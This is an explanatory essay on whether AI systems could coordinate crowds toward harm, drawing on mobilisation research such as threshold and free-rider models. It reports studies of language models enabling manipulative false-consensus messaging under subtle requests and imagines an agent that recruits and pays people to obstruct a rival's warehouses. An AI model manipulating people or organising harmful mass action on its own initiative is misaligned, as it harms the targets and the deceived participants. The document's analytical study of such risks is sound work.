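# Can AI Systems Coordinate Crowds Toward Harm, and How Would We Know?

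## What would it mean for an AI to coordinate a crowd toward harm?

Mobilisation is the process by which people who could act come to act together. Elections, strikes and charity appeals depend on it, and so do riots, harassment campaigns and bank runs. Unlike handbills and group chats, artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write an organiser's message, talk to the people who answer it and carry out some of the organiser's other tasks. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether such systems could cause harmful mass action, or make it easier for people who want it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, lists persuasion and political strategy alongside weapons development and cyber-offence among the AI capabilities that could cause mass harm.

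### Crowds, protest and harm

A crowd, in the broad sense used here, is any set of people whose separate actions add up to an effect that none of them could produce alone. They may be people standing in the same street, the owners of several thousand accounts who send abuse to one person on one evening, depositors who each withdraw their savings from the same bank, or strangers who are each paid for one small job and never hear of the others. The depositors need not share a purpose, since each is only protecting their own money, and the paid strangers need not know that a crowd exists. Timing usually matters more than agreement. For example, the same withdrawals would not damage the bank if they were spread over ten years.

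A crowd consists of people. When AI programs control a thousand accounts that appear to be separate people and all work toward one aim, those accounts are a swarm. A swarm matters here mainly because real people may mistake it for a crowd and join it.

Harm is harder to define, because lawful protest uses the same means. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* extends the protection of international law to assemblies online as well as in the street, and to preparations for them, including gathering resources, planning, publicising the event and travelling to it. The organisers of a peaceful march and of a riot may both open a group chat and set a time. An AI system's role in gathering a crowd is therefore not evidence that anything harmful happened there.

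The two cases differ in how the people who turn up behave. The Committee typically takes violence to mean physical force against others that is likely to cause injury, death or serious damage to property. Pushing, shoving and blocking traffic do not count, and non-violent civil disobedience can still be protected. One person's violence does not take away the others' rights, though someone who incites violence that is likely to follow may lose their own protection. The *Public disorder* entry in the UK Cabinet Office's 2023 National Risk Register, the public list of emergencies for which the government prepares, similarly excludes peaceful protest from the risk.

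The Committee wrote its standard for gatherings, and it fits a bank run or a harassment campaign poorly because neither involves physical force. A working definition of harmful mass action has to include not only injury and serious damage but also the intimidation of a target by many people at once and the loss of services on which others depend. Each person's act may be lawful, as withdrawing one's savings is, and the harm may come only from the combined effect of many such acts.

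Deceiving a crowd is wrong, but it does not by itself amount to coordinating the crowd toward harm. Suppose a foreign government uses invented supporters to draw people to a march, and the marchers walk peacefully through town and go home. The government has wronged them, and the deception is worth exposing, but the march is still peaceful. Persuasion is not wrong in itself. Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026), in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, treat strong one-sided advocacy as legitimate when it is transparent and based on evidence, and reserve "manipulation" for tactics such as strategic omission, coercive pressure and false consensus.

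### Four roles for an AI system

Language models and AI agents are the two kinds of software that matter most here. Developers make a language model by training a program on very large amounts of text until it can write, translate, summarise and converse. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, lists online purchases among the errands that agents already run. The difference is large for an organiser because a language model on its own produces words that somebody must then deliver, whereas an agent can send them, read the replies and follow up.

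An AI system could stand in four relations to a harmful crowd. The illustrations in the table are invented.

| Role | What the system does | Illustration | Who could be behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing material | Writes text or makes images, audio or video for others to use | A man with a grudge asks a chatbot for fifty angry letters about a clinic, each in a different neighbour's voice | Almost anyone, including a single person with no money |
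| Amplifying | Makes existing material more visible or makes it look more popular | Two thousand AI-run accounts repeat a rumour about a bank until depositors notice it | A state or an organised group with many accounts; a platform whose ranking software favours the rumour without anyone intending it |
| Assisting a human organiser | Handles planning, messages and records while a person decides | An extremist leader has an agent sort volunteers by town and answer their questions, and approves each step herself | Most plausibly a group, though also a state or a capable individual |
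| Organising on its own | Chooses whom to approach, what to ask of them and when | An agent with the instruction to hurt a rival firm recruits and pays people to obstruct its warehouses, a method its owner never suggested | Whoever set the goal, or nobody, if the system is pursuing an aim of its own |

Further down the table, software makes more of the decisions and people make fewer. The roles further down are not necessarily more dangerous. A system that only produces a forged recording could start a panic, while an autonomous organiser might recruit nobody. Real events would also mix the roles, and an inquiry would have to examine each one separately.

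A system pursuing its own aim could in principle fill any of the four roles. Bengio and colleagues call a system misaligned when it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. The expert study lists misaligned systems, malicious people and plain failures as sources of mass harm. The warehouse agent doesn't fit neatly into any one of these categories, because its owner wanted harm of some kind but the system chose to use a crowd.

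Some crowds would have no organiser. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that systems which share models, data or instructions can make the same error together, without any of them directing the others. If a million people ask assistants built on one model the same question about the same bank, and the model is wrong, they may all receive the same bad advice on the same morning. The queue outside the bank would look coordinated, but an investigator would find no plot behind it.

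### Presence and difference

After a riot or a panic, people will often be able to show that AI was involved, because some of the posts were machine-written or an organiser used a chatbot. This doesn't show that AI changed what happened. Suppose that 400 people attack a depot after a week of AI-written posts, but 390 of them would have come anyway, through friends or through posts that a person would have written instead. The AI then accounted for ten of the attackers. Logs, account records and payment trails can show that AI was involved, but finding its effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which logs don't record.

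In a table of threats from 2024 and 2025, Bengio and colleagues list confirmed uses of AI separately from whether AI contributed to the observed trend. For ransomware and the theft of data and passwords, they find signs that AI meaningfully helps attackers, but judge its contribution to the rise limited and probably secondary to other causes. For influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to change what a population believes or does, they call a contribution likely because several sources report that many operators use AI to scale up their work. Those reports are fair evidence that AI increased the volume of material, but weak evidence that the material changed what anybody did. Elsewhere in the assessment, they note that AI companies' own investigations had found little evidence of people widely sharing the content of such operations.

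One reason for the gap is that getting people to see content often takes more resources than making it. People pass through several stages from sympathy to action, and even a good tool adds few participants if it eases a stage where few people were stuck.

### Uplift

The usual name for the difference that AI makes is uplift: how much more people achieve with an AI system than with the best tools they would otherwise use. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio,

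U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without it),

where the people without AI keep their search engines and other ordinary tools. Taking those away as well would flatter the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition in which the AI works alone, since an apparent partnership may really be the system's own output with a person passing it along.

In an invented example, volunteers with phones and spreadsheets bring 20 people to a litter-pick. Volunteers with an AI agent bring 60, so U is 3. The agent alone brings 50. Dividing 60 by 50, the better of the two solo results, gives 1.2, which Vaccaro and colleagues call the synergy ratio. This suggests that the human organisers added little to what the agent could do alone. The agent's solo result is the most relevant one for an AI that organises on its own.

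The ratio has a weakness when the outcome is a number of people. Going from 2 participants to 10 and going from 2,000 to 10,000 both give a U of 5, but only the second would worry the police, so the absolute numbers matter too. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U, where people could do nothing without the AI, as a special warning that a new capability has appeared. Crowds will seldom produce an infinite U, because people organized mobs long before computers existed. A modest U could still matter a great deal when people's existing ability is large.

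*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. An AI system could make an organiser less effective, for instance by sending messages that recipients recognise as automated and ignore, and U would then fall below 1.

### Capability and propensity

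Uplift concerns the people who use a system, while capability and propensity describe the system itself. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that systems with similar capabilities differed predictably in task performance because they differed in propensities such as risk aversion.

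Shah and colleagues show how much a model's propensity to enable manipulation can depend on the wording of a request. They gave seven language models ten invented local disputes, on topics such as bike lanes and where to put a shelter, and asked for help arguing one side. When the request was for honest advocacy, most of the models wrote it well. Asking for the sharpest framing, with brief caveats and less room for opponents, raised the scores for enabling manipulation by an average of 1.17 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers asked outright for text that would create a false impression that reasonable people already agreed, Anthropic's Claude Haiku refused or redirected the request in all ten disputes, while Google's Gemma 4B did so in none. Yet Haiku's manipulation score had risen by 1.6 points under the subtler request. The exact sizes deserve little weight, because the study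 used ten scenarios and another language model was the main judge. Still, the pattern suggests that a model's refusal of a blunt request does not prove it will behave well when the request is subtler.

Whether capability or propensity matters more depends on who is behind the system. For misuse, capability sets the limit, because a determined person can rephrase a request or remove the safeguards from a model with downloadable weights. Developers' safety thresholds also mostly track capability. A system that organised people unprompted would need the propensity as well.

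Neither property determines how the AI affects people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. It counts how often a model used manipulative cues separately from how much participants changed their beliefs or behaviour compared with a group that only read information cards. A model might use such cues constantly but change few people's beliefs or behaviour.

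### When a local harm becomes a catastrophe

Most harmful crowds do local damage. British planners have a fairly concrete scale for anything larger. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* scores an emergency on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and security, according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) reserves "catastrophic" for the top score and gives large numbers of casualties and deaths and high economic costs as examples. Philosophers often use the term for something far worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through something like a permanent dictatorship. A crowd could plausibly cause a national emergency on the British scale, but it could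 cause a catastrophe in Bales's sense only as part of something bigger.

Four conditions could make mass action more than a local problem. One is that it happens in many places at once. A police force facing a single riot can borrow officers from neighbouring forces, but this stops working when those forces face riots too. The Cabinet Office therefore rates disorder at many sites across the country as worse than large-scale disorder in one city or region.

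Critical services in the British method include energy, water, health care, finance, telecommunications and the emergency services. The 2026 guide describes how a national power cut could quickly disrupt water, communications and transport. When services depend on one another, the number of people who take part is a poor measure of the damage.

Repetition matters because crowds tire and go home, and emergency plans partly rely on this. A system that could assemble a crowd of new people each night would wear down the responders instead. The remaining condition is that the crowd helps someone seize power. A crowd that intimidates election officials or gives a leader a pretext for emergency rule may disperse by morning, but the consequences can last for years. The 2026 register has a new entry on threats to and interference in democracy, though the guide does not link that entry to crowds or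 AI.

The conditions may also compound. Bales argues that harms can do much more damage when they interact than they would separately. If disorder broke out during a power cut, for example, the police would have to respond without reliable communications.

These scenarios are threat models, not forecasts. Bales compares building such models to the way NASA studies how a mission might fail: engineers examine failures that are plausible enough to deserve attention, without arguing that any will occur. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks anyone who alleges a cascade of this kind to specify the action that starts it, how it spreads and which barriers would have to fail. The AI need not stay involved after the first step, since a bank run, once started, grows as people see others queuing. But somebody has to join that queue first, and for most crowds the main barrier is that sympathisers who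 know where to go still stay at home.

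## What keeps large numbers of people from acting together?

Most people who agree with a cause never act on it. Researchers who study protest explain this by dividing mobilisation into stages, at each of which people drop out for different reasons. In 1987 the social scientists Klandermans and Oegema, drawing on research into the Dutch peace movement, identified four reasons people miss a mass demonstration. They may not sympathise with the movement, no one trying to recruit them may have reached them, they may lack the motivation to go, or something may prevent them from going on the day. Organisers have to address each of these differently. For example, a leaflet can bring someone who hadn't heard of the march, but it won't help someone who has to stay home with a sick child.

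### From sympathy to attendance

Losses at successive stages multiply. In an invented city of 100,000 people, suppose that half sympathise with a cause, organisers reach 20% of the sympathisers, 10% of the people they reach are willing to act, and 25% of the willing turn up. The turnout is

100,000 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 250.

The last two columns of the table give the result if everybody passed one stage while the other rates stayed the same.

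| Stage | Share who pass | People left | Turnout if everyone passed this stage | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathising | 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 2 times |
| Being reached | 20% | 10,000 | 1,250 | 5 times |
| Being willing | 10% | 1,000 | 2,500 | 10 times |
| Being able and taking part | 25% | 250 | 1,000 | 4 times |

Unwillingness to act is the main limit on the crowd's size in this city. Publicity that reached every sympathiser would bring 1,250 people, because nine in ten sympathisers still wouldn't want to act. Converting the whole city to the cause would only double the crowd.

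Doubling any of the four rates doubles the turnout, but these ceilings do not show which rate is easiest to raise. Reaching 40% of sympathisers instead of 20% may be much easier than making twice as many of them willing. Gains at different stages also multiply, so an organiser who somehow doubled all four rates would bring 4,000 people, sixteen times the original turnout.

Researchers have seldom measured how many people who plan to join a real event actually go. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (2017), a study of who joined a national climate demonstration, attributes this to the difficulty of surveying both participants and people who stayed away, before and after the event. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues did this at a Hong Kong university in 2016 for *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019). About 17% of the students they surveyed planned to join an annual pro-democracy march a week later, but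 only 3% reported afterwards that they had gone. Even if everyone who marched had planned to, more than four in five of the planners stayed away. Some of that loss may have been specific to that year, since a bookseller whom the mainland authorities had detained was due to lead the march but withdrew that morning, fearing for his safety.

### The free-rider problem

People may be unwilling to act together even when they badly want the result. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic explanation. It starts with the collective good, a benefit that nobody can feasibly withhold from one member of a group once the others have it. If campaigners win a tax cut, every taxpayer gets it, including those who did nothing. So even taxpayers who want the cut would each prefer that somebody else did the work, which is known as the free-rider problem.

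Olson put the individual's choice as an inequality. Let V_g be the gain to the whole group, F_i the fraction of it that goes to person i, and C the cost of obtaining the good. The person's own gain is V_i = F_i × V_g, and providing the good single-handedly is worthwhile if

V_i > C, which is the same as F_i > C ÷ V_g.

Suppose a thousand shopkeepers would each save £100 if the council dropped a charge, and a successful campaign costs £5,000. Together they would gain £100,000, but no single shopkeeper would spend £5,000 to save £100, so the campaign may never start. Now suppose one of them owns a chain and would save £10,000. She would gain even if she paid for the whole campaign, and her competitors would benefit without paying. Olson expected large groups to do worse than small ones because each member's share of the benefit usually shrinks as the group grows. Even when somebody pays, the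 group tends to get too little, because the payer stops once spending more would cost her more than she would gain, even though the others would still benefit.

A marcher contributes only a small part of the effort, so the condition needs adapting. One more person has reason to join if

(increase in the chance of success × value of success to that person) + private benefits > personal cost.

If someone would pay £1,000 for a change in the law, and joining a march makes that change more likely by one in 100,000, the expected benefit of marching is a penny, which is less than the bus fare. Unless the march offers something else, such as an afternoon with friends, a person who weighs only these costs and benefits will stay at home and hope that others go.

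Olson argued that in a large organisation nobody notices the loss of one contributor, so nobody else changes their plans because of it. He was answering the objection that people will take part because they think everyone else will stay away if they do. To the objection that people act out of loyalty or belief, he replied that patriotism is probably the strongest such motive in modern times, yet no major modern state has been able to support itself on voluntary contributions. This is good evidence about funding an army year after year, but weaker evidence about a single march, which requires much less of people. Many people do march, and Olson's approach can account for them by counting pride or anger as a private benefit. But unless somebody measures those feelings beforehand, this explanation could fit any turnout.

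Olson's free-rider problem restrains some harmful crowds much less than others. A depositor who joins a bank run saves her own money, so she has no reason to leave the withdrawing to others. Looters keep what they take, and a paid saboteur collects a fee. Sending one abusive message to a stranger takes a minute, so even a slight private satisfaction may be reason enough to do it. The free-rider problem is strongest where taking part demands a lot from each person and the only reward is one that everyone will share.

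### Waiting for others to move

Acting alone is dangerous even for someone who stands to gain from it. The first person to break a window runs a much greater risk of arrest than the five-hundredth. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a theory on this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the perceived benefits of joining begin to outweigh the perceived drawbacks. Granovetter called people with a threshold of zero instigators, because they act even when nobody else has. Riots were his main example, but he meant the model to cover strikes, rumours and audiences leaving a boring lecture as well.

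In his main example, 100 people are standing in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 has now seen one rioter and joins, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters has fallen from 100 to 1. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

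The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. In the altered crowd, F(1%) is 1%, so it stops at one person. A single additional participant, or what looked like one, would have been enough to set off the rest.

The result does not depend on such a tidy list of thresholds. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 25. When the thresholds clustered closely around that average, hardly anyone rioted. As he spread them out, the number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, passed roughly 12.2. The average stayed the same, but the wider spread meant that more people were ready to join early.

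Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Granovetter considered a city where residents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99% and crowds of 100 form at random. He calculated that 37% of these crowds would contain no instigator, and another 14% would contain exactly one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. Just over half the crowds would produce at most one rioter, even though all of them came from the same city and had the same grievances. A town that riots may not be angrier than one that doesn't, so it is risky to infer what people wanted from what the crowd did.

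Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Someone with a threshold of 20 may join when 17 others have, or hold back when 25 have. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members made such errors about 3% of the time on average and could drop out after joining. They drew the thresholds from Granovetter's bell-shaped distribution at its critical point. Without errors, a quarter of the crowds of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With errors, the crowds reached full participation within about 25 steps, because eventually someone joined early and drew in others. Groups of ten remained unpredictable, because they had fewer members who might join early.

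Granovetter's story, in which a riot fails because one person is missing, is a poor guide to large crowds where many people are already keen to act. It fits small groups and crowds with little time better. Simulated people can wait indefinitely for someone to act by mistake, but real people eventually leave.

In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, an essay on the problems with cascade models of this kind, Slee (2012) observed that they had become one of the main lines of argument in the debate over the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010. A serious practical problem is that nobody measures protesters' thresholds beforehand. An analyst who infers them afterwards from the order in which people joined can make the model fit almost any uprising.

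### What people know about one another

Thresholds depend on what people see others do, and people may hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran called it preference falsification when people under social or political pressure publicly express opinions they do not hold in private. A regime can then look popular while most of its subjects despise it, because each of them sees only the others' pretence. If a few people speak out, those with slightly higher thresholds may follow, and the change can surprise even the people who take part. Macy and Evtushenko list preference falsification among scholars' explanations for the unexpected revolution in Iran and the fall of the Soviet Union.

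In the Hong Kong survey, Cantoni and colleagues made a small measurement of the same thing. They asked some students directly about sensitive opinions and questioned others through a list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list are true of them, so nobody can tell which ones. Asked directly, 22% of students said they supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights. The list estimate was 17 percentage points higher. For independence, which 47% openly supported, the two methods gave no significant difference. The students were hiding support for violence but speaking freely about other opinions that the authorities also disliked.

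Even honest people may fail to act if they are unsure what the others know. The political scientist Michael Chwe studied this as a problem of common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose four neighbours, Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee, live around a small square. All four are willing to join a protest if sure of at least two companions, but each knows the views only of the two people next door. Ann knows that Ben and Dee are willing, and three people would be enough, but she doesn't know about Cal. If Cal were unwilling, Ben would be sure only of Ann, because he doesn't know Dee's views, and he would stay at home. Dee, not knowing Ben's views, would do the same. Ann therefore can't rely on either of them and stays at home, and so do the other three, for the same reason.

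If Ann, Ben and Cal now talk in one room, Ben learns nothing new about anyone's views, since he already knew that Ann and Cal were willing. But he hears them tell each other, so all three know that each can count on two companions, and they can go together. Counting messages would miss this change in who knows what about whom. An organiser who writes privately to 10,000 people reaches as many as one who makes an announcement in front of them, but only the audience at the announcement can see who else has heard.

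People often need to see more than one other person act before they join in. The sociologist Damon Centola and his colleagues distinguish simple contagions, which can spread through a single contact, from complex contagions, which need several. News of a march is usually simple, because one friend can tell you the date. Joining it is more often complex, because people want to see several others take the risk first. Granovetter had earlier noticed that, similarly, some people believe a rumour only after hearing it from more than one person.

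The kind of network an organiser needs depends on whether people must see several others join before they do. A woman with one acquaintance in each of five towns hears news early, but if only one person in each town's circle is marching, she may see only one marcher. Her cousin, whose five friends all know one another, may see all five decide together. Ties between distant groups can therefore spread news of an action quickly without getting people to join it. Ten messages from one account are a poor substitute for seeing several people join, unless the reader thinks they come from ten people.

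Whether someone joins a crowd also depends on who has already joined. In one of Granovetter's calculations, a man will riot once half the crowd is rioting, and 48 of 100 people are. Based on that count alone, we would predict that he stays out. But he knows 20 of the 100, and 15 of those 20 are rioting. If a friend influences him twice as much as a stranger, the weighted count is 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins.

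### Know-how and resources

Organised action is fairly rare, even though anger and sympathy are common. In 1977 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald drew from this the central idea of resource mobilisation theory, that a movement's access to money, labour and organisation explains more about its rise than grievances do. *Social Movement Theory Perspectives on Group Mobilisation, Radicalisation, and Violent Extremism* (Salman, Marsden and Lewis, 2025) describes this line of research as the study of how movements secure people, money and support to pursue their claims.

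Mass demonstrations take a lot of preparation. Rucht (2017), in *Exploring the Backstage*, found it puzzling that outsiders pay so little attention to this work, given that core organisers can list countless phone calls and numerous meetings with possible contributors and donors. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010), in *Open Closed Mobilization patterns*, separate three tasks in bringing sympathisers to a protest: telling them what is happening, where and when; convincing them that going is worthwhile; and helping those who want to go overcome obstacles. The last task has little to do with persuasion and sometimes means providing a seat on a coach.

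The social psychologists Smith and Thomas (2025) argue in *A primer on politicization, polarization, radicalization, and activation* that motivation alone does not lead individuals to act. People may come to see a grievance as shared, harden their views by talking to others who agree, and even come to accept violence, but Smith and Thomas regard all of these as sources of motivation. People also need enough capability, know-how and resources, which they acquire through a process Smith and Thomas call activation. In their account, a person starts to act after passing two tipping points, one for motivation and one for preparedness. They point out that if radical opinions regularly led to radical acts, political violence would be much more widespread than it is.

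Smith and Thomas's article is a conceptual argument and does not test where either tipping point lies. It is also somewhat unclear about the role of motivation. They treat political motivation as a necessary step towards collective action, but they also observe that people join violent groups because of money, family ties or coercion, and that volunteers in an emergency may need only to be equipped. They partly resolve this by reserving "collective action" for efforts to change or defend a political order. The exceptions are important for harmful crowds in the wider sense, because someone paid to damage a warehouse may have no opinion about its owner, though he still has to know where it is and be able to get there.

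People who are not protesting can still be prepared to act. Smith and Thomas cite a simulation in which severe repression of protest left a population radicalised but inactive, and ready to use radical tactics when conditions changed. Counting demonstrations alone would not have revealed this radicalisation.

### Why the stages depend on one another

The calculation for the invented city assumed that improving one stage does not affect the others. This is often false, sometimes because organisers start with the people most likely to agree. Suppose they expand from 10,000 sympathisers to all 50,000, but only 2% of the additional 40,000 are willing, compared with 10% of the first group. The expansion adds 800 willing people, of whom 200 turn up. With the 250 from the first group, the total is 450, rather than the 1,250 in the table.

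Thresholds can also cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose that, of the 10,000 people whom organisers have reached, 250 will go however many others go. Another 750 will go if they see at least 300 others going, and 2,000 more will go if they see at least 900. The remaining 7,000 will never go. The crowd stops growing at 250 people, which matches the table.

If the organisers reach 12,000 people with the same mixture of thresholds, 300 will go regardless. Those 300 are enough to bring in another 900, and the resulting 1,200 bring in 2,400 more, for a final crowd of 3,600. Reaching 20% more people has multiplied the turnout by more than 14, although the table gave 5 as the largest multiple that perfect reach could achieve. The share of people willing to go, which the table fixed at 10%, depends on how many others are already going.

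A campaign can also win over thousands of people who will join only after 900 others have, and still add nobody to a crowd that is stuck at 250. The campaign would look like a failure until some small change elsewhere made the crowd grow, and observers would then credit that change alone. This is one reason the measured effect of a tool at one event may poorly predict its effect at the next.

Taking part can also change what people do later. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2020), a further study in Hong Kong, used randomly assigned incentives to get some students to attend one protest. Those students were more likely to protest again a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. The funnel from opinion to action does not include this effect of past participation.

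### When more protesters mean fewer

Olson and Granovetter disagree about whether people are more likely to join a protest when they learn that many others are going. On Granovetter's account, larger numbers make protesting safer, so people whose thresholds have now been met should join. On Olson's, people have less reason to go because the others will manage without them. Cantoni and colleagues wrote that recent models of protest had mostly assumed that people are more likely to join when they expect others to, and they set out to test that assumption.

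Researchers surveyed students a week before the march of 1 July 2016. The students stated whether they planned to go and guessed what share of the other participants in the survey did, and they were paid a small amount for accurate guesses. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, 17%, which was higher than some had guessed and lower than others had. Two weeks after the march, all the students reported whether they had gone.

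Among the 873 students who had guessed too low, the information raised their estimate of other students' turnout by about 4.5 percentage points and lowered their own attendance by 2.1 points. Among the 361 who had guessed too high, it lowered their estimate by about 9.5 points and raised their attendance by 6.4 points. In both groups, attendance moved in the opposite direction to expected turnout, as Olson's argument would suggest.

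The percentages are based on just 37 marchers among the 1,234 students. Of those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who received the true figure marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who did not. Of those who had guessed too low, 8 of the 585 who received it marched, compared with 10 of the 288 who did not, a difference that chance could fairly easily have produced. The researchers checked their statistics by randomly reassigning the treatment 10,000 times on a computer, and the results held up about as well as before. The results also agreed across two separate groups of students, which supports the finding. Students reported their own attendance, but the march had been peaceful and they had little reason to hide that they went. For these students, the evidence supports the direction of the effect reasonably well but does not establish its exact size.

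Cantoni and colleagues suggest three explanations, with some evidence for each. First, once enough people attend to send the march's message, one more may add little; more altruistic students were more likely to go. Second, students believed that a bigger march was more likely both to succeed and to provoke a crackdown. Third, attending a small march is a clearer sign of commitment than attending a large one. Some students went after learning that turnout would be lower than they had expected. Their friends held stronger anti-authoritarian views, and the students may have wanted to impress them.

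The experiment refutes the assumption that higher expected turnout always draws people in. It tests Granovetter's model less directly, because in that model rioters watch others act a few feet away, whereas these students read a number about other people's plans on a screen. The students probably also knew already whether their close friends were going. Cantoni and colleagues mention a study of student protests in Chile in which peers' participation increased a person's own, but such studies cannot separate the effect of numbers from the effect of other information peers pass on, such as the time and place.

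Cantoni and colleagues do not expect their result to hold everywhere. Hong Kong then had a long-running movement and a government that tolerated small protests, so a supporter could miss one march without ruining the cause, and large crowds were riskier than small ones. They think larger numbers are more likely to attract people to a single uprising that will either topple a ruler or end in defeat, especially where the authorities would crush a protest of any size. The same distinction probably applies to harmful crowds. A depositor who hears that others are emptying their accounts has a stronger reason to empty hers, but someone about to join an online pile-on may see that a thousand people have already written and decide not to.

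## How much have new means of communication changed what crowds do?

Telephones, radio and social media each made it easier to reach many people at once, but whether they brought more people out is harder to establish. *Facebook Causes Protests* (2019), a cross-country study, describes two obstacles. Places with good internet access also differ from others in ways that affect politics, such as wealth, and unrest may itself lead people to join social networks. Simply comparing connected and unconnected places therefore proves little. The best studies rely on something that changed people's exposure to a medium but was otherwise unrelated to their behavior, such as a random draw, a technical failure or a range of hills. These studies cover events from before AI agents existed, so they provide a baseline for judging any effect of AI.

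### A reminder to vote

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports a randomised experiment on Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections. Nearly all the users saw a reminder to vote, with a button to announce that they had voted and pictures of friends who had already pressed it. One small group saw the reminder without the pictures, and another saw nothing. The researchers checked the public voting records of about 6 million users. The reminder with pictures raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, while the one without them made no measurable difference.

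The researchers estimated that the messages directly led about 60,000 people to vote, and another 280,000 indirectly, through friends who had seen them. Nearly all of this indirect effect passed between close friends, who interacted often on Facebook and probably also knew each other in person.

*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Turnout was 74.08% among the 14.5 million users assigned to see both a banner and news of friends' voting, and 73.91% among the 150,000 assigned to see neither. This gap of 0.17 points could be due to chance, but the estimate rose to 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44) after the researchers adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010. Each close friend assigned to the banner raised a person's chance of voting by a further 0.10 points. People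 had about five such friends on average, so the indirect effect was roughly twice the direct one.

The national totals come from multiplying these small numbers by very large ones. The matched users came from states with about 40% of registered voters, so the direct effect was

0.0024 × 14.5 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 87,000 votes,

which Jones and colleagues round to 90,000. They put the indirect effect at 180,000. The main weakness is precision, because putting the two ends of the confidence interval into the same formula gives anything from 11,000 to 160,000 direct votes. Voting is also safe, lawful and widely admired, and people can do it without waiting for anyone else, so most of the obstacles to a riot are absent.

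Ordinary studies would miss an effect this small. A simple experiment would need about half a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.24 percentage points from a turnout of 74%. Few researchers can run an experiment that large, which is one attraction of simulating the Facebook experiment with AI agents.

### Social media and street protest

Marching against a government is harder than voting. In December 2011, protests against electoral fraud broke out in many Russian cities. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) uses them to estimate how VK, the country's dominant social network, affected protest turnout. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and at first he approved each account himself, mostly for fellow students. Their friends and relatives at home joined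 early, so VK spread faster in the students' home cities. In 2011, cities that had sent more students of about Durov's age to the university still had more VK users. The number of older or younger students a city had sent made no such difference.

The number of Durov's contemporaries from each city therefore provides a rough natural experiment, as long as it affected protests only through VK. Economists call such a variable an instrument. The estimate is a fraction:

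effect of VK on protest = (effect of students on protest) ÷ (effect of students on VK use).

Enikolopov and colleagues studied 625 cities and found that 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest on the first weekend by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The increase in the chance of a protest is large, since only about 13% of the cities in their regressions had one.

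In 2023 the researchers published an *Online Corrigendum* because their coordinates for 58 cities were wrong. The error had distorted two control variables, each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg. With the right distances, the bottom of the fraction fell from 0.132 to 0.029, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The top was 0.059, so the estimate rose to about 2. Taken literally, this means 10% more users would make a protest about 20 percentage points more likely, but the confidence interval covered every value they tested. The F-statistic, a measure of an instrument's strength that economists usually want to be at least 10, fell from about 11 to 0.7.

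Enikolopov and colleagues attribute this to the two corrected distances being so closely correlated that a regression can hardly separate their effects. When they kept only the distance to Saint Petersburg, or used driving distances instead of straight lines, the instrument was strong again. In their preferred version, which uses driving distances, a 10% increase in VK users raises the chance of a protest by 4.3 percentage points and the number of protesters by about 18%. The 95% intervals are wide, from 1.6 to 11.6 percentage points for the chance of a protest and from about 1% to over 50% for the number of protesters.

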